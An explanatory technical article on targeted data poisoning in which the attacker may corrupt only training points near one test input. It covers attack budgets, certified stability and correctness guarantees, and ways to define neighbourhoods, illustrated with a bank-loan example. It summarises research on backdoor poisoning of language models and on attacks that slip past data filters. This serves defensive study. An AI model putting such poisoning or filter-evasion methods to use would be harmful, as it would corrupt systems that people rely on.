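# Data poisoning confined to the neighbourhood of a test input: the threat model and what defenders can guarantee

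## What does it mean to poison the data near one input?

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes errors later. The attacker does not alter the finished model or the inputs it receives in use. Most research allows the attacker to corrupt any part of the training data, up to some limit. In a narrower case, the attacker cares about a single future input and can corrupt only training examples that resemble it. An example would be a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's records, but only those of people in much the same position.

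### Training sets, classifiers and nearness

A training set is a list of examples, each pairing an input with a label. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) writes it as S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where every label is 0 or 1. A learner is any procedure that turns such a list into a classifier, which is a function that labels new inputs. In the bank's case, the inputs are past applications, the labels record whether the borrower repaid, and the classifier predicts whether a new applicant will repay.

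To compare two applications, the bank needs a feature map, which is a function that turns each raw application into a vector of numbers, such as income, debt and years in work. The vectors lie in a feature space, and a distance function measures how far apart any two of them are. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, stress that "near" has no meaning until someone has chosen both the feature space and the distance function. Engineers may design the features by hand or let a neural network learn them, and a poor choice can make prediction impossible. The choice of features and distance also determines which training points an attacker confined to "nearby" data can reach.

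Nearness matters because similar inputs tend to share a label. The k-nearest-neighbour method relies on this when it gives a new input the majority label among the k training points closest to it. Chen and Shah explain that the method does well when few inputs fall close to the boundary between the classes.

As an invented example, suppose the bank holds 10,000 past applications, and 50 of them lie in the neighbourhood N(x), the region of feature space around a new application x. All 50 borrowers defaulted. An attacker relabels 30 of them as having repaid. This changes only 0.3% of the training set but 60% of the neighbourhood, and a vote among the 50 nearest points now approves the loan by 30 to 20. The 60% is the local fraction, which is the relevant measure for a learner that relies mainly on nearby points.

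A linear classifier is less local, because it draws one flat boundary through the whole feature space and fits it to all 10,000 points at once. Even so, a handful of bad labels may be enough to change its answer at one input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the labels of two training points, out of thousands, was enough for a linear classifier to read a handwritten "0" from a standard collection of digits as a "4". The paper counts an attack as successful if some linear classifier fits all the altered labels and gives the wrong answer at the chosen digit, whether or not the victim's training procedure would settle on that classifier. Two changes therefore make the error possible, but more might be needed to cause it under a particular training procedure.

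### Three aims of a poisoner

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack as a sequence. The attacker first finds a way into the data collection, perhaps through web scraping or an outside vendor, and then crafts examples that blend in with honest ones. Training on these examples shifts the model's decision boundaries, and the attacker benefits once the model is in use. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes three aims. Availability poisoning tries to make the model unusable by degrading it on all inputs. Targeted poisoning tries to change the prediction on a small number of chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to react to a hidden trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which the attacker must later add to any input they want the model to misread.

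The loan applicant has the second aim. Hanneke and colleagues also imagine a marketing campaign that plants posts in shopping forums so that a language model will associate one product with good experiences, and an attacker who wants a self-driving car to speed up at a stop sign. None of these attackers gains from a model that is bad in general. If the credit model visibly fails, the bank will retrain it and the applicant will have achieved nothing.

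Targeted poisoning is hard to notice because it can succeed while overall accuracy hardly changes. NIST observes that availability attacks, by contrast, usually show up in ordinary performance figures. An attacker who controls labels need only insert several examples with the wrong label. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tests the simplest version, in which these examples are exact copies of the target.

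Some inputs are much easier to poison than others, so the average success rate over random targets is a poor guide to any particular one. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and tried to make a model misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes in turn. They altered at most 1% of the training data, by changes too slight for a person to see, and left every label correct. The average success rate over these 900 attacks was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked in every one of eight trials, while 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

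### The instance-targeted game

Theorists describe targeted poisoning as a game with a fixed order of moves. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) sets out the following version.

1. The adversary picks a probability distribution over labelled examples. (This is a way of demanding guarantees that hold for every distribution, however unkind.)
2. Chance draws a clean training set S of n examples and, independently, one target example (x, y).
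3. The adversary sees both S and (x, y), and alters up to a share η of the examples in S, which gives a corrupted set S′.
4. The learner receives S′, without knowing x or which examples are false, and produces a classifier.
5. The learner wins if the classifier gives x the label y, and loses otherwise. Its predictions everywhere else are irrelevant.

The third step breaks ordinary learning theory's assumption that the training data and the test input are independent. Suppose a bank sets aside 1,000 past applications and finds that its model is right on 97% of them. The bank learns something about the next applicant from this result only because nobody arranged the training data with that applicant in mind, whereas in the game the attacker has done so. Hanneke and colleagues note that the corrupted set S′ is no longer a fair sample from the distribution. Worse, the way it is unfair depends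 on x.

An extension of the bank example shows how much it can matter whether the attacker sees the applicant before choosing which labels to change. Suppose the 10,000 applications fall into 200 equally common groups of 50, every member of a group has the same true label, and the learner predicts by majority vote within the group. An attacker who may relabel 30 applications, but must choose them before knowing who will apply, can overturn only one group's vote, because each group takes 26 false labels. The model is then wrong for 0.5% of applicants. An attacker who sees the applicant first can use the same 30 labels on that applicant's group and succeeds every time, even though each corrupted model is still right for 99.5% of applicants.

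Hanneke and colleagues study the probability, over the draw of S and (x, y), that *there exists* an S′ within the attacker's reach such that the learner, when trained on S′, gets x wrong. Because "there exists" is inside the probability, the attacker can use a different S′ for each x. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) also lets the adversary change its corruptions from one test example to another. Since the learner does not know the target, it has to guard against an attack on practically every input at once.

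Chornomaz and colleagues use almost the same arithmetic in one of their proofs. They imagine d coins, each with its own unknown bias, and a training set of tosses spread evenly among them. An attacker who can alter a share η of all tosses, and who alters only the target coin's, controls a share of about ηd of that coin's tosses. With 200 coins and η at 0.3%, that share is 60%. Chornomaz and colleagues warn that this calculation is conclusive only if the other coins carry no information about the target coin, a caveat that applies to any argument about nearby data. If the biases are related, a learner might infer the poisoned coin's bias from the honest tosses of the rest. To rule this out, their proof has the adversary draw each bias independently at random. A real bank's applicants are presumably not independent in this way, and one group's repayment record does help predict the next group's.

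### Counting the attacker's budget

No guarantee is possible against an attacker who can rewrite the whole training set, so every result assumes a budget that limits the attacker's changes. In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) write this budget as b, the largest number of examples the attacker may change, and define separate classes of attack for replacing examples, flipping their labels, adding new ones and removing old ones. The same b can have different effects in different classes. Relabelling 30 of the 50 applications near x wins the vote there, but adding 30 false applications to 50 honest ones gives the attacker only 37.5% of the neighbourhood, which is too few to win.

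Gupta and colleagues measure how robust a dataset is at a given input by the smallest number of label changes that would make the attack succeed. They prove that deciding whether this number falls below a given threshold is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Their tool therefore computes lower and upper bounds on the number.

Other papers state the budget as a share of the training set, and a fixed number of poisoned examples is a smaller share of a larger set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports backdoor attacks on language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents worked reliably, and 100 did not work. Since the larger models trained on more text, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the small pieces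 of text a model processes) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The figures are for backdoors, so they do not apply directly to attacks on a single input, but they show that a tiny poisoned share is poor evidence of safety.

The effect of an attack near one input also depends on where the honest data lie. Suppose the bank's records grow tenfold, to 100,000, while the attacker still controls 30. If the neighbourhood of x grows in proportion, to 500 applications, the local fraction drops to 6%. If the new records all come from other kinds of borrower, N(x) still holds 50 points and the local fraction is still 60%. The global share is 0.03% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a harmless attack from a decisive one.

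### Stable predictions and correct predictions

A defender who cannot find the false examples may still be able to prove something about a prediction. There are two kinds of proof, and it is easy to overestimate what the weaker one guarantees.

A stability certificate is a proof that the prediction at x is the same as it would have been without the attack. In Gao and colleagues' definition, the learner returns a label and a number b, with a guarantee that no attacker with budget b could change that label by altering the training set. The defender can compute b from data that may already be corrupt when the attack is relabelling or replacement. If b changes turn the clean data into the corrupted data, then b changes can also turn it back, so the clean set is among those the guarantee covers.

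The definition says expressly that the promise holds whether or not the label is right. Here is a prediction that is stable and wrong:

Of the 50 applications near x, 48 ended in default and 2 in repayment, but the applicant at x would repay. If an attacker relabels any 22 of the 50, "default" still wins the vote by at least 26 to 24. The prediction therefore withstands 22 label changes even though it is wrong.

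The certificate is still valid in this case, but the applicant differs from the neighbours in some way that the features don't capture. Balcan and colleagues give a more extreme example, a learner that ignores its data and answers "negative" to every input. No attack of any size can change its predictions, but they are right only for inputs that are in fact negative.

Stability is still worth having, because it separates the harm an attacker can do from the errors a learner makes without an attack. Chornomaz and colleagues observe that the error rate under attack is at most the ordinary error rate plus the rate at which an attacker can change predictions, and at least the larger of the two. If a model errs on 5% of inputs without an attack, and an attacker could change its answer on 3%, it errs on between 5% and 8% under attack, and a stability certificate addresses only the 3%.

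A correctness certificate is a proof that the prediction at x is the true label. It requires an assumption about the true labelling function, usually that it belongs to a known hypothesis class, such as the linear classifiers. The learners of Balcan and colleagues return a label and a level η. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the true function is in the class and the attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the data. Suppose the attacker can corrupt up to 30 points. The true function fits all of the clean data, so it makes at most 30 mistakes on the corrupted data. The learner cannot identify the true function, but if every function in the class that makes at most 30 mistakes gives x the same label, that label must be correct. The inputs on which all these functions agree form the agreement region. Outside it, at least two functions that could be the true one give different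 labels, so a learner that certifies only correct labels must abstain. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can do better.

An attacker that stays within the budget cannot cause a confident error, but it may still be able to increase the disagreement around x until the learner declines to answer, which is enough for some attackers.

A correctness certificate is more useful when the defender can justify assuming a narrower class of classifiers. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that with a very flexible class, some classifier will fit the training set perfectly and label x positive, while another will fit it perfectly and label x negative, so the learner must abstain even if nobody has poisoned anything. They therefore rank classifiers by complexity and guarantee the label on condition that the true function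 is not too complex. One of their measures uses the distance from x to the classifier's boundary, so a classifier that labels x negative when it is surrounded by positive examples counts as complex. This is sensible when the examples around x are clean, but less obviously so when the attacker may have written most of them.

Under all of these definitions, the attacker may place false examples anywhere in feature space. The bank's attacker has less freedom, since all 30 false examples must fall inside N(x) and the 9,950 applications outside it are clean. But the 50 applications inside N(x) are the ones most similar to the applicant's, and the attacker controls 30 of them, a majority. What can a defender guarantee about the prediction at x if all 30 must lie near x?

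## How does a confined attacker differ from an unrestricted one?

A confined attacker plays the instance-targeted game, but every false point must lie inside N(x), the neighbourhood of the test input x. Each input's neighbourhood must be fixed before the attack begins, because otherwise the attacker could redraw it to include any point.

Because the attacker is confined, the bank can work out N(x) when the applicant at x arrives, and it then knows which records are suspect and which are honest. Against an unrestricted attacker, every record remains suspect. A bank that trains a single model in advance cannot use this knowledge during training, because it does not yet know x. To use it, the bank has to keep the records and consult them again when an application comes in.

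### Five ways to corrupt a neighbourhood

Gao and colleagues define their classes of attack without reference to location. The table below adapts their definitions by restricting each class to N(x), since no published paper appears to state these restricted classes for a single target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest. It requires every point that the attacker adds to belong to a fixed set C, which gives confined insertion if C consists of the points in N(x) with either label. However, the attacker in that paper wants to raise the error rate over all inputs, and C is usually much larger than a neighbourhood, for example every image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

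The figures in the table assume 50 honest points in N(x) and a budget of b = 30, all of which the attacker spends.

| Confined attack | Unrestricted class | What the attacker may do | Points in N(x) afterwards | Largest local fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Flip | Change the labels of up to b points in N(x) | 50 | 60% |
| Swap | Replace | Remove up to b points in N(x) and put other points in N(x) in their place | 50 | 60% |
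| Insertion | Add | Add up to b points in N(x) | 80 | 37.5% |
| Overwriting | Replace | Turn up to b points from anywhere into points in N(x) | 50 to 80 | 60% |
| Deletion | Remove | Remove up to b points in N(x) | 20 | 0% |

Insertion and overwriting are both forms of placement, which means putting a new point inside N(x).

The attacks differ in how many changes they need. Suppose the 50 honest records split 30 to 20 in favour of default, and the bank takes a majority vote inside N(x). Relabelling or swapping six records gives repayment a majority of 26 to 24, because each change takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. An attacker who can only insert, or only delete, shifts the margin by one vote at a time and needs 11 changes. If all 50 borrowers had defaulted, deletions alone could not produce a majority for repayment.

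Relabelling, swaps, insertion and deletion leave the data outside N(x) unchanged, but an attacker who overwrites may destroy honest records there to make room for false ones near x. The outside data then contain no false points, but up to b points of the attacker's choosing are missing. For example, if the 40 borrowers just outside N(x) are the best remaining guide to the applicant, an attacker with a budget of 30 can remove most of them. A defence that relies on clean data outside N(x) therefore has to allow for missing points whenever overwriting is possible.

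Gao and colleagues also let the attacker put the altered training set in any order, which can matter when a learner processes examples in sequence. The confined attacks above keep the original order, since reordering would affect data outside N(x).

### Which guarantees carry over

Every confined attack is also an unrestricted attack, so a guarantee against the unrestricted attacker also holds against the confined one. Let C_b(S, x) be the collection of training sets that a confined attacker can produce from S, and let A_b(S) be the collection that the matching unrestricted attacker can produce. Every set in C_b(S, x) differs from S by at most b changes of the permitted kind, so it also belongs to A_b(S). A stability or correctness certificate for A_b(S) therefore covers C_b(S, x) too. This follows from the definitions, without any assumption about the learner, the data or the shape of N(x).

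Confinement can therefore raise the smallest budget that makes the prediction wrong, or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it.

The budgets have to match in kind and in units. A certificate against label flips does not cover insertion. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) counts the samples that an attacker inserts or removes, so a swap counts twice, as one removal and one insertion. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, count the points that appear in one version of the training set but not in the other. Relabelling one record also counts twice, because the record with the old label disappears and one with the new label appears. They certify a language model's use of software tools against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the dataset, wherever the changes fall. For a bank with 10,000 records, a certificate of that size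 would cover 50 insertions near x but only 25 relabellings. Balcan and colleagues compare training sets of equal size and measure the share of examples that differ. Under their definition, a relabelling or a swap counts once, and insertion is not covered.

An unrestricted certificate is sometimes enough to rule out any successful confined attack. Let m be the number of honest points in N(x). A confined attacker can relabel only those m points, so if the prediction at x withstands m label flips anywhere in the training set, it withstands every confined relabelling attack, however large the budget. The same holds for swaps and deletions if the certificate covers m replacements or m removals. But m does not limit placement, since an attacker with 3,000 false records can put all of them next to the applicant.

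An impossibility result for confined attackers also applies to unrestricted ones, but the converse does not follow. Gao and colleagues prove that no learner can reliably learn linear classifiers when the attacker can replace a constant share of the training data. That attacker can place the replacements anywhere, so the proof does not by itself show what a confined attacker can do.

A confined attacker cannot poison records outside the neighbourhood of the test input. Any stronger guarantee against this attacker must come from those records, so a learner that ignores them is no better protected than it would be against an unrestricted attacker.

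### From the global share to the local fraction

For relabelling and swaps, the local fraction is b/m and the global share is b/n, where n is the size of the training set, so the local fraction is n/m times the global share. In the bank's case n/m is 200, so a global share of 0.5% is enough to corrupt the whole neighbourhood. For insertion, the local fraction is b/(m + b), which approaches 100% as the budget grows but never reaches it if the neighbourhood contains any honest points.

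In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) study a fully local learner, which gives every member of a group the group's most common training label and ignores everyone outside it. If the group makes up a share γ of the population, they prove that 2γn label flips, twice the group's expected size in a training set of n records, are enough to make the learner misclassify the group, except with probability exp(−9γn/5). With γ = 0.5% and n = 10,000, the theorem gives 100 flips. This is more than a typical sample requires, because it covers samples in which the group is nearly four times its expected size. If the group has exactly 50 records, 26 flips are enough.

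The global share still matters for a learner that can predict at x from distant data. In one proof, Gao and colleagues use such a learner, which trains only on √(n/b) training points drawn at random. An attacker who does not know the draw will usually fail to corrupt any of the drawn points. With 10,000 records, 30 of them false, the learner trains on about 18, and the chance that any of those is false is at most about 5.5%. This bound is the same whether the 30 false records lie near x or are scattered across the whole space.

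However, the learner has only 18 examples, of which an average of 0.09 come from N(x), so it can label x correctly only if the pattern that governs the rest of the feature space also holds at x. Gao and colleagues assume such a pattern by requiring the true function to belong to a hypothesis class that is learnable from clean data. They show that when b grows more slowly than n, learning remains possible with enough data. This holds even if the attacker corrupts every point in N(x), provided that N(x) holds a shrinking share of the data. But the guarantee covers the average error over targets, so a small set of unusual inputs may remain exposed.

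The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues describe, concerns unrestricted attackers but helps connect the two situations. It holds that the number of poisoned points a learner can tolerate at a given test input is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of clean samples that the most data-efficient learner needs to predict that input correctly. In the bank example, if 20 random records are enough to predict whether the applicant will repay, the conjecture gives a tolerance on the order of 500 false records. If the prediction requires a record from N(x), a learner needs about 200 random records to expect to see one, and the tolerance falls to the order of 50, which is the number of points in N(x). So when distant data don't help with the prediction, the number of nearby points sets the scale of the tolerance.

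A description of an attack needs the number of records in N(x) and the extent of N(x) in feature space, as well as the fraction of records that are false. Three false records out of five and 300 out of 500 are both 60%, but the second attack requires a hundred times as many false records, and the 200 honest records in that neighbourhood are far better evidence than two. The extent of N(x) matters most when the attacker controls everything inside it, because the nearest honest records then lie at or beyond its edge. The farther that edge is from x, the weaker the evidence those records provide about x.

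The defender may not be able to observe all these quantities. After relabelling or swaps, N(x) holds as many points as before, so the bank can get the original number by counting. After insertions, it might count 80 records. If it trusts its estimate that the attacker can add at most 30, it knows only that at least 50 are honest.

### Where the restriction could come from

A defender should assume confinement only if something, such as limited access, prevents the attacker from acting elsewhere. For example, a contractor who assigns labels only to applications from self-employed borrowers in one town can relabel only those records. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that systems constantly collect new data such as product reviews and insurance claims, whereas an attacker who wants to modify existing records must first break into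 the system. Many real attackers can therefore insert records but not relabel or swap them, and inserting a record affects a vote less than relabelling or swapping one.

Limited access confines an attacker in feature space only if the attacker cannot fake the features. A broker who may submit applications only from farmers can still reach the rest of the space by inventing farmers with the incomes and debts of lawyers. To prevent this, the bank would need to check those details independently. Chornomaz and colleagues give the example of a business that injects fake likes, shares and comments into a social network's data to influence what particular users see. If the business can create any kind of account, it is not confined to accounts that resemble its targets, even if those are the ones it creates.

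The design of the system can have a similar effect. If the system reads only the records in N(x) when it predicts at x, corruption elsewhere cannot change that prediction. Ghitu and Wicker discuss a related arrangement in which a language model answers a question from retrieved documents, and the attacker corrupts those documents. Such a design effectively confines the attacker, but assuming confinement then gives no stronger guarantee, because it rules out only changes that could not have affected the prediction. An unrestricted attacker who can replace b records does exactly as much damage as a confined attacker who can overwrite b.

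If the system reads the k nearest records instead of all records in a fixed region, an attacker can also change which honest records it reads. The attacker can push honest records out of the k by inserting points very close to x, or bring in more distant records by deleting points. The feature map must also be safe, because an attacker who can corrupt its training data may be able to change which records count as near.

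Data filters can also confine an attacker. Steinhardt and colleagues model a filter as a feasible set, the set of points the defender is willing to train on, so the attacker gains nothing from a point outside it. To confine an attacker to N(x), a filter would have to reject every false record elsewhere. The bank's filter could do this if, for example, the bank could check all other kinds of borrower against an outside register. Ordinary outlier removal is much weaker, since the attacker can still place points in a broad region around each class.

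A filter is also less reliable if the defender fits it to data the attacker has already corrupted. Steinhardt and colleagues tested this on images of the digits 1 and 7, using a filter that discards points too far from the centre of their class. When the filter used the true class centres, the classifier's error stayed at or below 4% under every attack they tried, even with poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data, and they could certify an upper bound of 7%. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data, the same amount of poison shifted the filter and raised the error to 40%, though they could still certify the classifier's resilience at 5% poison or less. Their bounds are approximate and concern average error, but a filter meant to keep false points inside N(x) would also be less reliable if it were fitted to poisoned data.

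A smaller permitted region does not always mean less harm. Suya and colleagues prove that linear classifiers are safer against attackers who want general damage when the permitted set C is small and the classes are compact and far apart. This result does not extend to attacks on a single target. A neighbourhood can occupy a tiny part of feature space and still contain all the records that a local learner uses for its prediction at x.

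The attacker may also stay near x by choice, because nearby points do the most damage per change. A defender should not base a guarantee on that choice. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that common filters stopped every existing attack they tested, because those attacks were not designed to evade filters. They then designed attacks whose points would pass the filters, and raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% with 3% added data. An attacker who learns that the bank distrusts records near the applicant can likewise move the false records a little further out.

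The condition applies to everyone who might tamper with the data. Suppose two dishonest applicants, at x and x′, each corrupt only their own neighbourhoods. When the bank assesses the applicant at x, it is wrong to treat all the data outside N(x) as honest, because the false records near x′ lie there. Access limits and filters therefore have to hold for all contributors at once.

### Small perturbations and arbitrary substitutions

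Some work on certified training also uses small regions of feature space in its threat model, but centres them on the training points. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) let a bounded attacker choose a limited number of training points from anywhere in the dataset and move each by at most a distance ε. The attacker may also be able to change labels. A confined attacker can move a point from one side of N(x) to the other but cannot touch a point outside it, so neither threat model is a special case of the other.

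Suppose N(x) is a ball of radius r around x. By the triangle inequality, two points in the ball are at most 2r apart, so a swap moves a training point by at most 2r. A certificate for b perturbations of size ε = 2r, in the same distance and with label changes allowed, therefore covers b swaps. Using such a certificate is likely to be wasteful, since it also protects against moves of the same size everywhere else in the space. It does not cover the insertion of a new point, or the overwriting of a distant record, which may move much further than 2r.

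The method, called Abstract Gradient Training, follows an ordinary training run and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every model parameter. At each step it computes how far the worst permitted corruption could push the parameters and widens the limits to match. If every model within the final limits gives x the same label, the prediction is stable. For an unbounded attacker, who may add or remove arbitrary points, the training procedure must cap the influence of each point, or the limits could grow without bound. The method never certifies an unsafe prediction, but it can fail to certify a safe one because the limits may include models that no attacker could produce.

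One could adapt the calculation to relabelling or swaps inside N(x) by choosing the worst corruptions at each step only from the points in N(x). *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to machine unlearning, which concerns how a model would have turned out if certain records had never been in the training set. The calculation is the same as for deletion, but it doesn't require anyone to have a hostile motive.

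The latest version, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026), removes the approximation by writing the attack, the entire training run and the final prediction as a single optimisation problem. Each training point has a variable that equals 1 if the attacker changes the point and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the budget. Solving the problem gives the worst possible attack, and so determines exactly whether the prediction can change. In one variant, a changed point must stay within ε of its old position. In another, the attacker may replace it with any point from a bounded region that does not depend on the point removed.

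This replacement region could be N(x), which would turn the second variant into an exact test for overwriting. Fixing the switches at 0 for all training points outside N(x) would turn it into a test for swaps. The published constraints require every training point, changed or not, to lie in the replacement region. Honest records outside N(x) would violate them, so the requirement should apply only when a point's switch is 1. If N(x) is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, other inequalities in the formulation already enforce this conditional requirement, and the general one can be dropped. If N(x) is a ball, the solver would need an extra conditional constraint.

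Such a test would be practical only on a small scale for now. The experiments achieve exact certification for small linear models, and each certificate holds for one random starting point and one ordering of the data. The number of training points is also fixed, so attacks that insert points would need a different formulation.

### True labels in harmful places

A clean-label attacker may add only correctly labelled examples, but may put them anywhere. Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, give an example where this freedom matters. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label of every input is negative. The learner knows only that the positive inputs, if any, form one interval, and it guesses the longest open interval that contains no negative training example. To make the learner mislabel x, the attacker adds negative examples in the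 other gaps until the gap around x is the longest. If the same attacker were confined to the gap around x, it could add only negative examples there, which would split the gap and help the learner.

A learner is immune to this attack if it chooses the shortest interval consistent with the data, or no interval if it has seen no positive examples. Blum and colleagues extend the idea to any class of classifiers in which the overlap of two permitted positive regions is also permitted. The learner labels an input positive only if every classifier that fits the data does. New correctly labelled examples can only enlarge the region it labels positive, and never beyond the true region, so they cannot turn a correct prediction into an error.

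Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, by contrast, are not learnable under this attack if the data may lie arbitrarily close to the decision boundary. If there is a gap between the data and the boundary, learning is possible, but the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. These results assume that the attacker can add any number of examples. If the attacker can add at most t, about dt/ε training examples are enough to keep the share of attackable inputs below ε. Here d is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For some classes, no learner can do substantially better.

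Adding correctly labelled points can do harm even if the attacker has no target. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, let an adversary add such points after seeing the clean data, then test the learner on a new, independent input. Under this attack, all known optimal learners for two-class problems can lose their optimal error rate. Learners whose guarantees rest on uniform convergence keep them. Uniform convergence means that every classifier in the class has nearly the same error on the sample as on the population.

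A confined attacker can use any labels but can add points only inside N(x), whereas a clean-label attacker can add points anywhere but must label them correctly. An attacker under both restrictions cannot flip a correct majority vote inside N(x) if all points there share the true label of x, since every added point is a correct vote. If the true boundary runs through N(x), the attacker can still flip the vote by adding correctly labelled points from the other side.

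### Attacks on a whole group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to each other under some distance function, which is almost the definition of a neighbourhood. It also measures the attacker's budget relative to the subpopulation, so if the training set contains m members of the group, an attack at rate α adds αm poisoned points. At rates of 0.5, 1 and 2, poisoned points make up one third, one half and two thirds of the local data.

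However, the attacker's aim is different, because they want to raise the error rate on the whole group, including members unknown at the time of the attack, while leaving predictions for everyone else unchanged. Jagielski and colleagues note that their model reduces to targeted poisoning when the group shrinks to a single point. Their attacker also knows less than the one in the instance-targeted game, having a separate sample from the same population but no access to the training data. A group attack may succeed without causing an error at a particular x, and a confined attack on x may leave the rest of N(x) almost unaffected.

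Attackers who target a group may prefer to place their poison inside it, but they don't have to. In the simplest attack, they add members of the group with a false label, because such points reduce accuracy on the group and do little harm elsewhere. In the stronger attacks on images, they start from these points and adjust the features to increase the damage. The only constraint is that the pixel values remain valid. An adjusted point may end up outside the group, so a defender can't assume that all the poison lies within it.

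## How should the neighbourhood be drawn?

The bank example assumed that 50 records lie near the applicant. To find them, the bank needs a rule for deciding whether a possible record x′ belongs to N(x). The rule determines how many honest records share the neighbourhood with the false ones, and which records the bank can treat as clean. The table gives five common rules, where φ is the feature map and d is the distance function.

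| Neighbourhood | x′ belongs to N(x) if | What the defender chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-radius ball | d(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ r | The radius r |
| k nearest points | d(φ(x), φ(x′)) ≤ d_k(x), the distance from x to its k-th nearest clean training point | The number k |
| Cluster | φ(x) and φ(x′) have the same nearest cluster centre | The number of clusters |
| Shared attributes | a(x) = a(x′), where a lists attributes such as town and occupation | The attributes |
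| Kernel | K(x, x′) ≥ τ, where the kernel K is a similarity function | The kernel and the threshold τ |

### A fixed radius or a fixed number of records

Suppose the bank describes applicants by income alone. It holds a record at every multiple of 100 around an income of 40,000, but only at every multiple of 10,000 around 200,000. With a radius of 1,000, the neighbourhood of an applicant earning 40,000 contains 21 records, while that of an applicant earning 200,000 contains one. If all the honest labels agree, an attacker must relabel 11 records to win the vote in the first neighbourhood and one in the second.

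If the bank uses the 21 nearest records instead, the attacker has to relabel 11 in both neighbourhoods. But the richer applicant's neighbourhood then covers incomes from 100,000 to 300,000, so the bank compares the applicant with people who earn half as much, and a confined attacker may put false records anywhere in that range. Where data are sparse, a fixed radius gives too few votes, while a fixed k includes votes from people who are not much like the applicant.

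Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tested both rules as classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They set the radius r to 4 for the digits and 20 for CIFAR-10, because the two sets have different numbers of features. They set k to 5,000 for both, which is the number of training images in each CIFAR-10 class. Smaller values of k or r gave better accuracy without an attack, but the guaranteed accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples rose. A neighbourhood large enough to resist many poisoned examples may therefore include points that are not near the test input in any ordinary sense.

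One inserted record can shift the margin by two votes, because it can also push an honest record out of the k nearest. In a fixed-radius ball, it can shift the margin by only one. The bank also cannot observe d_k(x), because that distance is measured in the clean data. Thirty false records placed exactly at x would make the observed 50th-nearest record closer than the 50th-nearest honest record.

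If the attacker can insert at most 30 records, the bank can safely set the boundary at the 80th nearest observed record. At least 50 of the nearest 80 are honest, so the 80th is at least as far from x as the 50th nearest honest record. The boundary therefore covers the whole original neighbourhood, though the bank may also distrust some clean records outside that neighbourhood.

### Clusters, attributes and kernels

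A cluster is a group of points that an algorithm finds in the data. Jagielski and colleagues feed images through one layer of a neural network, compress the resulting vectors, and assign each to the nearest of 100 centres. This rule adapts to the shape of the data, but it fails near the borders between clusters. With centres at incomes of 40,000 and 60,000, an applicant on 49,000 is grouped with someone on 25,000 but not with someone on 51,000, so a false record at 51,000 would fall outside N(x) despite being close to the applicant.

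A person can read groups defined by shared attributes, but adding attributes soon makes the groups too small. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide 10,000 applications into as many as 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten records each on average. When Jagielski and colleagues grouped people in a census dataset by education, race and gender, the group sizes varied so much that they dropped every group with more than 100 members or fewer than 10.

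It is also hard to know which attributes matter. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) found meaningful attributes related to how easily an attacker could poison selected groups, but had difficulty extending the pattern to others. Two applicants who share every listed attribute may still differ in how exposed they are to poisoning.

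The most familiar kernel is the Gaussian, K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²). It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length scale ℓ. A threshold of τ = 0.5 selects the points within about 1.18ℓ of x, so this neighbourhood is a fixed-radius ball and has the same problem when data are sparse.

Some other kernels do not measure closeness. The linear kernel multiplies matching features and adds up the products, so a record with twice the applicant's value on every feature scores as more similar to the applicant than the applicant itself does. A high enough threshold would therefore exclude the applicant from its own neighbourhood.

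### When the attacker helps to draw the map

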